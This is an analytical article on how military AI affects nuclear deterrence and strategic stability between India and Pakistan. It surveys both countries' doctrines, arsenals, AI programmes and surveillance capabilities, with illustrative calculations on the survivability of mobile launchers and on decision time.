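# Indian and Pakistani perspectives on AI, deterrence and strategic stability in South Asia

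## India's and Pakistan's nuclear forces and military AI

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours with a long-running dispute over Kashmir. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have kept developing warheads and missiles since. Their armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for surveillance, air defence, drones and sorting battlefield data. Scholars of the region disagree about how this affects deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by making its consequences intolerable. Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that doubts it could retaliate may feel pressure to use its weapons early.

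Concern about computers in nuclear command predates India and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. In 1988 K. N. Singh, then India's minister of state for external affairs, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that advances in sensors and data processing left command systems "in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Topychkanov (2020) quotes the speech at the start of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays on South Asia published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

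The SIPRI volume uses "artificial intelligence" broadly, to mean any computing technique that lets machines solve problems that once needed a human mind. Machine learning is the branch in which a program derives its rules from data, and autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention. SIPRI's term "nuclear weapon system" covers warheads and missiles as well as networks for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), early-warning radars, and equipment for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). A program that sorts satellite pictures can therefore belong to a nuclear weapon system without playing any part in a launch. Strategic stability, in the working definition SIPRI takes from the analyst Pavel Podvig, is a state of affairs in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent.

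### Two nuclear postures

India's government set out its nuclear doctrine in a short press release in January 2003, which remains the main official text. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises the doctrine as a promise of no first use, under which India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and that retaliation is to be massive. As an exception, India keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its orders, and a Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons.

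Topychkanov reported in 2020 that many experts doubted India's no-first-use pledge because India lacked an effective submarine missile force and was building missile defences. Presumably, they reasoned that a country unsure it could retaliate has a motive to strike first, and that missile defences work best against the few weapons an enemy has left after such a strike.

India also has to deter both China and Pakistan. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who compile SIPRI's warhead estimates, give the fullest current account of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals in *World nuclear forces* (2026). They find that over the past decade India has put more of its resources into longer-range weapons that seem meant for China, though the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. Pakistan cannot easily tell which Indian improvements are aimed at China. South Asian Voices (2026) describes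 the result as a strategic chain, in which India's responses to China alarm Pakistan. Indian writers often object to the phrase "strategic stability in South Asia" because it leaves out China, which they regard as the main threat.

SIPRI (2026) estimates that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier. It lists 12 as deployed and 178 as stored, whereas it listed none as deployed in 2025. Press coverage emphasised the change, as in The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026), but the yearbook chapter behind the figure is more tentative. Kristensen and Korda write that India "may have started to deploy" a small number of warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. They infer this because India has begun to put missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that keep a weapon ready to fire, and to send a missile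 submarine on deterrence patrols. Both practices make more sense with the warhead already fitted. The figure of 12 is therefore best read as a judgement about probable practice. IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* points out that India's government has acknowledged neither the estimate nor any change of doctrine.

Pakistan has about 170 warheads, the same as a year earlier, and SIPRI lists none as deployed. Its declared posture differs from India's in almost every respect. Pakistan has not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. Under a policy it calls full-spectrum deterrence, which is directed only at India, it holds tactical, operational and strategic nuclear options to deter both conventional and nuclear attacks, from a limited incursion to an all-out assault. It has built short-range tactical nuclear weapons for use against forces in the field. India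 describes its own nuclear weapons as a response to others' weapons of mass destruction.

Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, explains in the SIPRI volume how Pakistan guards these weapons. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division serves as its secretariat. Commanders of the strategic forces have custody of the missiles and aircraft, while the Strategic Plans Division controls the warheads centrally and stores them elsewhere. Sial presents this as an answer to the "always–never dilemma", the problem that a nuclear weapon must always work when the leadership orders it and must never work otherwise. Storing the warheads separately helps meet the "never" requirement, but it slows a launch in a crisis because someone first has to bring warhead and missile together.

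Neither country can keep this arrangement for submarines, which must carry their warheads at sea. Sial expects Pakistan's planned sea-based weapons to turn what she calls recessed deterrence into a ready arsenal, but those weapons are still being developed and tested. India appears to have made this shift already, if SIPRI's reading of the patrols is right. Both countries are also working on missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets. India tested one, the Agni-V, in March 2024. Pakistan's equivalent, the Ababeel, has had only a few successful tests, with more than six years between them, and Kristensen and Korda think it unlikely that Pakistan had deployed it by January 2026.

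### The SIPRI volume of 2020

The SIPRI collection grew out of a workshop that SIPRI and Sri Lanka's Pathfinder Foundation held in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019. The workshop began at a tense time, eleven days after a suicide bomber killed Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. That month, the Indian and Pakistani air forces both used combat aircraft of types that can also carry nuclear weapons. The book appeared in April 2020 as the third in a series, after volumes on the Euro-Atlantic region and East Asia.

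Eight people wrote for the book, subtitled *South Asian Perspectives*, including its editor, Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher then at SIPRI. The two Indian contributors are Kritika Roy, an analyst at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, and Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral. Sial is the only Pakistani. The others come from Russia, the Netherlands and Sri Lanka. Only three chapters are therefore by citizens of India or Pakistan, the two nuclear-armed states the book is mostly about. That is a small sample of either country's thinking, and none of the three contributors speaks for a government.

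The contributors agreed that AI could improve early warning, command and the physical security of weapons, and so make each state feel safer, but that the same techniques could make a state doubt that its own weapons would survive a first strike. Topychkanov judged adoption in both countries modest compared with the United States, China and Russia, with Pakistan's progress even less visible than India's. Because so little AI was in service, the contributors did not accept that it could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, though most thought it could affect stability and wanted the governments to act early.

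That assessment of the technology is more than six years old. It describes a time when India had a task-force report and some laboratory projects, and Pakistan's air force had not yet opened its AI centre.

### India's programmes

India's defence ministry convened an AI Task Force in 2018, with members from government, the armed services, universities and industry. Its final report, delivered that June, recommended that India become a significant power in military AI. The report listed nuclear warfare among the relevant fields, alongside aviation, naval, land, cyber and biological warfare, but did not specify any nuclear uses. According to Kulshrestha, the task force also considered lethal autonomous weapons, both with a human approving each action ("in the loop") and with a human supervising and able to intervene ("on the loop"). The task force also urged the government to work with start-ups,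 which was sensible because India's commercial software industry was well ahead of its state arms factories.

The older institution is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a laboratory of India's Defence Research and Development Organisation. As of 2020, most of its work concerned handling information. Its Command Information and Decision Support System was meant to store tactical reports, filter them, match those that refer to the same object and show a commander the merged picture. Another project supplied methods for ranking options against several criteria and for using game theory to allocate scarce resources. CAIR also built robots for surveillance and for inspecting parts of the Tejas combat aircraft. Topychkanov noted that although CAIR had worked on AI for strategic systems for about two decades, neither Indian author could name a CAIR product directly linked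 to nuclear forces.

India added a higher layer of administration in 2019. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) describes two new bodies: a Defence AI Council, which the defence minister heads, and a Defence AI Project Agency, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces. Khan also mentions efforts to set up test sites, run training courses and manage data better. Military AI spending is harder to trace. The main budget figure in the SIPRI volume is the 30.7 billion rupees (about $462 million at the exchange rate Kulshrestha uses) that India allotted in 2018 to Digital India, a general digital technology programme. That figure gives little indication of what the armed forces spend on AI.

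Roy did not expect any of this to reach the armed forces soon. She argued that India's risk-averse procurement procedures made it slow to adopt new military technology, and that Indian planners saw machine learning as a way to improve existing systems, not replace them. She thought that putting autonomy into "mission-critical" systems, in which she included missiles and nuclear weapons, would take many years and probably another revolution in AI. Drawing on her work, Topychkanov's concluding chapter added that AI was still unreliable and hard to control, which alone was likely to make India cautious.

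After six years, the prediction has proved more accurate for nuclear weapons than for the rest of the armed forces. Khan lists automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted ISR and counter-drone systems among India's conventional forces, along with tests of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. This is much more than a reader of the 2020 volume would have expected by now. But Khan lists only categories of systems, and credits them with faster responses and better targeting without giving test results or a combat record for any of them.

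The evidence of AI use closer to India's nuclear forces consists mostly of hints. According to Saalman, the director of India's state missile laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory uses AI to streamline production of missiles including the Agni and Prithvi, both of which have nuclear-capable versions. Using AI in production may improve the missiles, but it has no influence on when anyone fires them. The navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that monitors propulsion, power and damage aboard its next generation of warships, including nuclear vessels.

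The evidence for AI in aircraft is less clear. India's French-built Rafale fighters can carry nuclear weapons, and Saalman links the Rafale to an image processor from the French company Thales that is claimed to process reconnaissance images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Indian aircraft may not have this processor, since one of the articles Saalman cites for it describes an upgrade announced in November 2024, two years after the last delivery to India. In April 2025, India also signed for 26 naval Rafales, which Saalman calls AI-enabled but acknowledges that the exact nature of the AI is unclear.

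Roy's argument therefore needs a qualification, because although slow procurement delays the systems India designs itself, a foreign aircraft or drone can arrive with its maker's software already installed. India can acquire AI this way without ever deciding to do so as a matter of nuclear policy. No public evidence contradicts her on mission-critical systems in the strict sense.

The fighting of May 2025 provides limited evidence about either country's use of military AI. India's government afterwards credited Akashteer, the army's automated air-defence control network, with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles. Such a network combines data from many radars and assigns targets to guns and missile batteries. The government owns the system, and its claim came without the engagement records outsiders would need to separate the software's contribution from that of the weapons and crews. This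 sort of automation also does not necessarily involve machine learning. India's conventional strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases are similarly weak evidence, because a missile hitting an airfield shows that someone had the coordinates but not how they got them. Khan writes that both countries are building AI into drone navigation, targeting and swarm coordination, but the use of drones in combat does not show that they relied on AI, since humans may have piloted them throughout.

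The Indian government says little about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. A 2022 catalogue from the Department of Defence Production covers military AI applications from surveillance to logistics, but according to Saalman it does not contain the word "nuclear", which the task force had used four years earlier. Indian envoys have declined to discuss the connection with her. Most Indian commentary on the subject comes from retired officers and academics.

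### Pakistan's programmes

Pakistan's best-known automated nuclear system is the Strategic Command and Control Support System, which serves the National Command Center. Sial, drawing on a 2016 article by Mansoor Ahmed for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as "fully automated" and says it gives the leadership a continuous picture of all strategic assets in peace and in crisis.

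Those two words are easy to misread. The passage describes automated monitoring, in which the system shows people where the weapons are and what condition they are in. It does not suggest that the system can order or carry out a launch, and it does not mention AI. In his conclusion to the same volume, Topychkanov nevertheless lists the system among those "enabled by AI", though he acknowledges that its developers and the extent of its AI "evade analysis". An automated display can run on ordinary software, so the case for calling this one AI is weak.

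Sial's firmest evidence comes from her visits to the Strategic Plans Division, which holds Pakistan's warheads. She saw digital access controls in use there, including thumbprint readers, retina scans and facial recognition, the last of which is AI by any current definition. These controls help prevent unauthorised use, the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, and have no bearing on targeting. She also names uses that Pakistan might want in future, such as automatic target recognition, early warning and decision support, and cites its fear of a pre-emptive Indian strike as a motive.

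The air force's work on AI has been the most visible since then. It opened a centre for AI in August 2020, a few months after the SIPRI volume came out, and Khan now speaks of several dedicated research centres. In February 2026 it held an exercise called Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions while units also practised cyber, space and electronic operations. Reports called the exercise "AI-enabled" and said it took place in a "highly contested, congested and degraded environment". The exercise shows the capabilities the air force wants, but it is unknown how well the software performed against an opponent trying to deceive it. Khan adds that the army is investing in AI-enabled ISR, cyber capabilities and drones, mainly to offset India's technological lead.

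Foreign suppliers matter at least as much to Pakistan as to India. Pakistan flies the Chinese CH-4 drone and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Roy recorded Indian concern about the deepening partnership between China and Pakistan as early as 2020. A closer partnership could plausibly extend to software, data or training. The supply of drones is well documented, but it is not enough to conclude that China has helped Pakistan put AI into its nuclear forces.

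Much less is known about Pakistan's programmes than about India's. Topychkanov attributes this to differences in open sources. India's state and independent media give outsiders a sense of the scale of its programmes, whereas open sources on Pakistan are incomplete and analysts have to rely on indirect signs. Researchers in both countries also tend to avoid subjects that might expose their own side's vulnerabilities. Saalman's 2026 survey, the most detailed recent one from SIPRI, covers China, India and the United States but has no chapter on Pakistan. The claim that Pakistan lags behind India is probably true, given its smaller resources, but it rests partly on the lack of public information.

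### Control over launch

Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have delegated the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to a machine, and neither has signalled that it wants to. Sial thought it unlikely that Pakistan would do so even if it had very little time to react. Khan, writing in March 2026, finds that keeping this decision with humans is the one clear point of agreement between the two governments, which otherwise differ on military AI. Pakistan wants a binding international treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. India prefers flexible norms under existing humanitarian law, and told a United Nations meeting in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential when such weapons are used.

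The case that India and Pakistan have kept AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons rests mostly on a lack of evidence that they haven't. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems around the world, and that analysts assume it mainly supports work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Analysts have to assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. The assumption is still reasonable for India and Pakistan, because both countries' doctrines reserve the decision for a council under the prime minister, and their leaders have no obvious reason to give it up.

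Keeping a human in charge of launch is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because that person can still depend entirely on a machine for information about what is happening. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally agree that humans should control nuclear decisions but have no consensus on what such control consists of. India has not endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, an international declaration on military AI that stresses human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Prakash Menon, a retired Indian general, argued in 2023 that India should declare that it will never let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Khan has since proposed that both governments make a public commitment of this kind, which would require no inspections or treaty.

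## AI surveillance and the survival of Pakistan's nuclear forces

Pakistan's land-based nuclear missiles travel on trucks. In a crisis the trucks would leave their garrisons and hide, and an attacker would have to find them before it could destroy them. Pakistani writers on AI worry above all that it will make the finding easier. Saima Aman Sial made the case in Topychkanov's volume of 2020, and much later Pakistani work follows her line. Filled out a little from those later writers, the argument has four steps:

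- Pakistan's nuclear forces survive through concealment and mobility.
- AI will let India combine satellite pictures, drone footage and intercepted signals, and so locate mobile launchers faster.
- India has accurate missiles to hit what it finds, and is building missile defences to stop whatever Pakistan still manages to fire.
- Pakistan must therefore fear a disarming first strike, and will disperse its forces, build more of them, send some to sea or keep them readier to fire.

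There is good evidence that Pakistan relies on mobility. *Stability under Pressure* (Rabia Akhtar, 2026) lists six types of road-mobile nuclear-capable missile that Pakistan appears to operate, from the short-range Nasr to the Shaheen-II, and two more under development. Sial adds that Pakistan's geography is a disadvantage, because launchers close to an enemy's border are harder to hide and easier to reach.

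But mobility protects a launcher only once it has left its base. Since Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, an attacker striking without warning would aim first at fixed storage sites and garrisons. The worry that AI could help find mobile launchers therefore applies mainly to a crisis in which Pakistan has begun to disperse them.

### From detection to strike

Armed forces divide an attack on a moving target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, uses this sequence in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) to explain how automation speeds up an attack. To hit a Pakistani launcher, the attacker must first notice it, perhaps because a long vehicle is missing from its usual shed. The attacker then works out the launcher's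 exact position, follows it as it moves, chooses a weapon that can arrive in time, fires, and checks for a hit. If the weapon misses, the attacker starts again from the first step.

AI helps most with finding, fixing and tracking. A program can compare today's satellite picture with yesterday's and flag the changes, tell launchers from fuel tankers by their shape, or match a radio transmission to a vehicle that a drone has seen. Human analysts can do all this too, but more slowly. However, software cannot detect what is inside a tunnel, and a program that searches a whole country makes many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 launchers are hidden among 100,000 heavy lorries. A program that recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes only 0.5% of the lorries for launchers would report about 48 real launchers and 500 false ones. Decoys would add to the false reports.

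Movement makes a launcher even harder to find. A hypothetical launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 6.7 km of its last sighting after ten minutes out of view, an area of roughly 140 square km. After an hour, the radius is 40 km and the area is about 5,000 square km, 36 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the time. These are upper limits, since missile trucks are heavy and keep mostly to roads that can bear them. If just three suitable roads lead away from the last sighting, the attacker has to check only about 20 km of road after ten minutes.

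Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. A subsonic cruise missile travelling at 850 km/h takes about 35 minutes to cover 500 km, long enough for the launcher to drive 23 km. A supersonic missile at 3,000 km/h takes ten minutes, by which time the launcher could be anywhere within an area of 140 square km, unless a drone keeps it in view and the missile can take corrections in flight. A launcher that has stopped to hide or prepare for firing is much easier to hit.

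The attacker could try to make up for poor information with a bigger explosion. If a nuclear weapon wrecks any truck within 2 km, covering the whole ten-minute circle for just one launcher would take at least a dozen weapons. Covering the one-hour circle would take at least 400, more than twice the size of India's arsenal. Any shortening of the gaps in observation through AI would therefore help an attacker greatly, and Sial is right to single it out.

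### India's satellites and drones

India can observe Pakistan from space far better than it used to. In 2003 its best imaging satellites showed details about 6 metres across, enough to make out a hangar but almost useless for observing vehicles. By 2018 it had at least six satellites that could show details of between 0.6 and 1 metre, sharp enough to tell one type of missile from another. It also had two radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud and can detect a launcher at a known location. Commercial operators sold even sharper images. Another commercial source, Planet, had about 150 small satellites that together photographed the same places daily at a coarser 3 to 5 metres, good enough to show whether the support vehicles have left a missile base.

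For a moving target, the time between pictures matters more than their sharpness. When an operator has only a few satellites, days can pass between visits to one place, and cloud can stretch the wait for a usable picture to a week or two. Daily visits are enough for monitoring buildings and garrisons, but they do little against a launcher that can drive 960 km between pictures. Even if satellites passed over every two hours, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 20,000 square km. India has launched more satellites since 2018, so its gaps are probably shorter now, but tracking a vehicle requires gaps of minutes. Noureen Akhtar and Mahmood (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies and Deterrence Stability in South Asia*, report that India is exploring automatic processing of satellite data. That would shorten the time between taking a picture and understanding it, but the next picture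 would not come any sooner.

Drones can fill gaps in India's tracking of Pakistan's mobile launchers. India's Israeli-made Herons can fly up to 1,000 km from base and circle over almost any part of Pakistan. With a suitable radar, they can pick out a vehicle leaving a suspected storage site and photograph it on the move. But Herons are slow, and Pakistani fighters and Chinese-built air-defence missiles can shoot them down, so India would have to suppress those defences first. Noureen Akhtar and Mahmood write that in May 2025 India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence positions ahead of later raids. To hunt for launchers, India would have to do this on a far larger scale, across the whole country and for as long as the search lasted. This would also alert Pakistan that an attack had begun, and Pakistan would then move its launchers.

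*AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025) reports that India has 140 AI-based surveillance systems, consisting of cameras, sensors and drones, along its borders with Pakistan and China. These may well help India watch the frontier, but a camera there can't follow a missile truck a few hundred kilometres inland.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

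Finding most of Pakistan's launchers would not be enough to prevent retaliation, since a single surviving missile could destroy much of a city. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Pakistan has 50 launchers and that India destroys each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. If the probability rises to 0.99, the chance that none survives is about 60%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, India would need a probability of about 0.999 for each.

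Even a probability of 0.9 is hard to reach. To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find, fix, track, target and engage it. If the five steps are equally difficult, each must succeed about 98% of the time to give 0.9 overall, and 99.8% of the time to give 0.99.

This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but real failures come in groups. A storm grounds every drone at once, and an early warning sends every launcher out of its garrison. Both help Pakistan, but shared conditions can also help India. If all the launchers use the same type of radio and India learns to recognise its signal, it may find them all. In an extreme case, the attacker finds every launcher nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Each launcher still faces a 90% chance of destruction, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.5% in the first calculation to 90%. The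 reassuring figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check beforehand. Pakistan's planners have reason to worry about a shared weakness they haven't noticed, although India's planners would be gambling if they relied on one.

Missile defence lowers the standard a first strike has to meet, because interceptors may stop missiles that survive it. Sial points to India's $5.2 billion purchase of five regiments of the Russian S-400 air-defence system, and to two Indian interceptors, one for high altitudes and one for low. If five missiles survived a first strike and India's defences had a hypothetical 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all five would be only about a third. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation has claimed a success rate of 99.8% for its layered system, which would raise the chance of stopping all five to 99%. Few outsiders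 would accept that success rate without evidence from realistic tests.

Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who did much to shape Pakistan's nuclear policy, doesn't appear to accept it either. Noureen Akhtar and Mahmood report his view that neither missile defence nor the S-400 will give India immunity. As an adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, he has good reason to sound confident. But if he means it, the people who run the arsenal fear disarmament less than the academics who write about it do.

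Two of Sial's other examples are weaker evidence than she suggests. She argues that India showed it could hit Pakistan's long-range missiles when it destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019. But an attacker knows a satellite's orbit days ahead, while a missile arrives with minutes of warning and may release decoys. She also argues that India showed it could put several warheads on one missile when it launched 104 satellites on one rocket. Aiming warheads at separate targets is harder than releasing satellites, though India later tested a missile designed to do so, in 2024.

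### India's counterforce options

Whether India wants to be able to disarm Pakistan is a separate question from whether it can. Clary and Narang (2019), two political scientists who work in the United States, made the best-known case that India is tempted by counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Part of their evidence comes from the writings of former officials. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, argued in a memoir that if Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons, India would be free to undertake a "comprehensive first strike". B. S. Nagal, a retired general who once headed India's Strategic Forces Command, has advocated the option of striking first. He wrote in 2019 that this would require "real time, day and night, all-weather and multi-mode" surveillance able to find and follow Pakistan's nuclear weapons in the field.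 The calculations above help explain why he thought such extensive surveillance was necessary.

The rest of the evidence comes from the weapons India has built. A country that means only to destroy cities in retaliation has little use for very accurate missiles or an 800 km version of the supersonic BrahMos cruise missile. India's missile defences also suggest aims beyond such retaliation. *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation*, a South Asian Voices review of the two authors' work, notes that a shift to targeting Pakistan's nuclear forces would depart from India's stated doctrine.

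Yet Clary and Narang conclude that India "is far from achieving the ability to execute counterforce strikes" against Pakistan's nuclear forces. They think India's surveillance is too poor for conventional weapons to destroy the launchers, so India would have to use nuclear weapons to compensate for not knowing their exact locations. Sial cites their work on India's missiles but leaves out this judgement. They still support her in one respect, because they hold that merely pursuing counterforce options feeds an arms race and gives both sides reasons to strike first in a crisis.

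Indian opinion is divided. When Narang first presented the thesis in 2017, the Indian defence journalist Ajai Shukla was among the analysts who supported it, according to War on the Rocks. Sethi rejects it. In an article with "ghost hunting" in its title, listed on The Diplomat's *Counterforce* page, she maintains that India's basic philosophy of nuclear deterrence has not changed. Much of the hardware can also be explained without a plan to disarm Pakistan. Putting several warheads on one missile is a cheap way to preserve India's ability to retaliate against China, and most of the satellites also serve civilian users. Clary and Narang acknowledge both points. Their evidence shows that some senior Indians have thought seriously about disarming Pakistan and that India's options are growing, but not that any Indian government has adopted such a plan.

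### Uncertain retaliation and the perceived gap

In a 2026 paper, Sethi replies more generally that although AI can improve the search for mobile missiles and perhaps for submarines, an attacker can never be certain that a first strike will disarm its enemy completely. She argues that this uncertainty is enough to maintain deterrence. A leader considering such a strike would judge it by its worst plausible outcome, not the average one. In the hypothetical case above, even a 99% chance of destroying each launcher leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives.

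This is a strong reason to doubt that India would attack deliberately, but Sethi's guarantee applies only to states with "reasonably secure" retaliatory forces, and Sial questions whether Pakistan's will stay reasonably secure. Sethi also does not think that leaders will always reason well. She warns that a state with too much faith in its AI could make "a huge miscalculation", and that a state which believes it has fallen far behind may adopt a riskier posture, whether or not that belief is correct.

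Sial, a Pakistani, and Sethi, an Indian, agree on this last point. Sial wrote in 2020 that nuclear postures may depend more on a rival's perceived use of AI than on its actual use, and that secrecy makes the problem worse. Sethi quotes a 2018 paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which suggested that AI may be destabilising because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". If so, the engineering arguments are less decisive than they seem. Even if India were decades from tracking every launcher, Pakistan might still disperse its forces early in a crisis, because its commanders can't verify how far India has got. Exaggerated accounts of Indian AI, including those by Indian manufacturers and Pakistani academics, could therefore be destabilising even if the technology falls short of them.

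Better surveillance might also reduce tensions. Topychkanov suggests that AI-assisted satellite imagery could help each country interpret the other's movements correctly, particularly under an agreement on shared aerial monitoring. Pictures of launchers still in their garrisons would be reassuring, but an attacker could also use them to target the launchers.

### Money, China and Pakistan's own AI

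The fear of an AI gap reflects a real gap in resources. India's defence budget for 2025–26 is about $81 billion and Pakistan's about $9 billion, and India's economy is more than nine times as large. Mirza and Mujahid add that a global index of AI capacity ranks India 10th and Pakistan 76th. They also contrast India's 2024 plan to invest $1.25 billion in AI with the $1.67 million that Pakistan put into a national robotics centre in 2018. The comparison is loose, since the sums come from different years and pay for different things, and the index covers AI in general rather than its military use, but India's lead is still clear enough.

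India's ninefold budget advantage doesn't give it an equal advantage in finding launchers, because it spreads the money over a much larger force and has to prepare for China as well. Hiding launchers also tends to be cheaper than finding them, since an inflatable decoy truck costs much less than a satellite. If Pakistan placed 150 convincing decoys among 50 launchers, India would have to watch 200 objects.

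Pakistan also has help from China. It has few imaging satellites of its own and relies on China's BeiDou satellites for military navigation. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy chief of army staff, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the May fighting. Pakistan's military denied that it had outside support. Singh's claim is plausible given how closely the Chinese and Pakistani air forces train together, but it came from one side and without published evidence. If the claim is true, Chinese satellites could help Pakistan's launchers survive by showing Indian missile units or aircraft preparing to attack, which would give Pakistan time to disperse, though they couldn't hide the launchers. Chinese air-defence missiles help more directly, by threatening the drones that India would need for tracking.

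Pakistan could use AI in similar ways. According to Mirza and Mujahid, its air force is developing software that combines data from several sensors; Sial fears India's use of the same technique. Pakistan could use the software to detect preparations for an attack or to plan routes that avoid known satellite passes. There is no public evidence that it does either.

Rabia Akhtar, who directs a security research centre at the University of Lahore, concludes more broadly that India's conventional superiority is "more complex and less absolute" than it looked before May 2025. The air fighting gives her view some support. Mirza and Mujahid say Pakistan shot down six Indian aircraft, and India has admitted losses without confirming that number. But success in an air battle is only indirect evidence about the safety of missile trucks.

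### Evidence and assertion in recent Pakistani work

Later writers have more material to draw on than Sial had in 2020. Mirza and Mujahid give the fullest inventory of laboratories, drones, border sensors and military AI centres on both sides, but they mostly assert the link between these and nuclear survivability. They write that India's swarming drones can specifically attack nuclear delivery vehicles, but the report they cite is about the army receiving its first batch. They describe Pakistan's Shaheen-III missile as equipped with AI, citing only news of a flight test. They also say that both countries used AI effectively in May 2025, but mostly describe drones, missiles and jamming. The Indian targets they list for those days include several air bases, which are fixed sites.

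Zafar Khan, who heads the Balochistan Think Tank Network, is more sceptical. His talk appears in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a conference report from CISS, the Islamabad institute where Sial works. He doubts that AI will be able to find and destroy targets with near-perfect precision, and expects states to develop countermeasures that keep their retaliatory forces hidden. He also points out that human commanders, armour and artillery remained decisive in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, wars that enthusiasts cite as victories for AI. His scepticism is a useful corrective, but he presents no data on Pakistani launchers or Indian sensors and doesn't say what the countermeasures would be or how much they would cost. He also starts by proposing that AI may favour the attacker and ends by suggesting that it may favour the defender, without fully explaining the change.

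Rabia Akhtar writes the least about AI, which she mainly lists among other pressures on Pakistan, but she gives the fullest account of Pakistan's response. Her account allows a rough test of Sial's predictions. Pakistan has expanded its road-mobile force and is developing the Babur-3 cruise missile for submarines and the multiple-warhead Ababeel, which is meant to deny India confidence in its missile defences. Sial also predicted growth in numbers and readiness, but SIPRI's latest estimates for Pakistan show neither. Akhtar attributes the changes Pakistan has made to India's missile defences, precision weapons and growing willingness to use force, so Pakistan would probably have made most of them without AI.

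Pakistan's new Army Rocket Force Command could matter more for AI than Akhtar suggests. Pakistan announced the command in August 2025 to operate its conventional missiles, partly to separate them more clearly from its nuclear ones. In another limited war, India would have good military reasons to hunt the conventional launchers, and software trained to recognise missile trucks could also detect nuclear launchers. Pakistan would then see Indian drones following its nuclear forces and would have no reliable way of knowing that India was looking for conventional launchers.

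## How AI changes the time available for decisions

If missiles followed those drones, Pakistan's leaders would have only minutes to work out what kind of attack had begun. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor to Topychkanov's volume, puts ballistic missile flight times in the region at under ten minutes. That is right for the shortest routes between major bases and cities, but flight time varies with the distance and how high the missile flies.

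The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a missile on an ordinary arc takes about eight minutes to fly the 580 km from Pakistan's Sargodha air base to New Delhi, and about the same from Agra to Lahore. The longest route they considered, 2,000 km from near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram in southern India, takes 13 minutes. A missile between the United States and Russia takes about 30. Missiles with longer ranges fly faster, so at these shorter ranges flight time grows roughly with the square root of distance. Sargodha to New Delhi is about 7% of the typical US–Soviet distance, but the flight takes a little over a quarter as long.

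An attacker can shorten the flight further by firing a longer-range missile at a nearby target on a low path. The physicists simulated a missile with a maximum range of about 1,080 km, loosely based on Pakistan's Ghauri. On a path that never rose above 54 km, it covered 611 km in 312 seconds. In the worst case, a missile could therefore reach either capital in about five minutes.

### Dividing five minutes

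India confirmed in 2002 that it had bought an Israeli Green Pine radar, which can detect missiles. Mian and colleagues imagined one at Ambala, about 440 km from Sargodha. Because the Earth curves and a radar must point slightly above the horizon to avoid ground clutter, it would not detect the missile until about 87 seconds after launch. Another 20 seconds of tracking would show where the missile was heading, leaving about 200 seconds for everything else. The table compares this with an American timetable that Mian and colleagues take from the analyst Bruce Blair.

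| Step | United States, 30-minute flight | India, five-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | About 30 seconds, by satellite | About 90 seconds, by radar |
| Judge whether it is real | About 3 minutes | About 20 seconds of tracking |
| Consult leaders and decide | About 10 minutes | At most 200 seconds, shared with the next step |
| Send the order and launch | About 5 minutes | Whatever consultation leaves |

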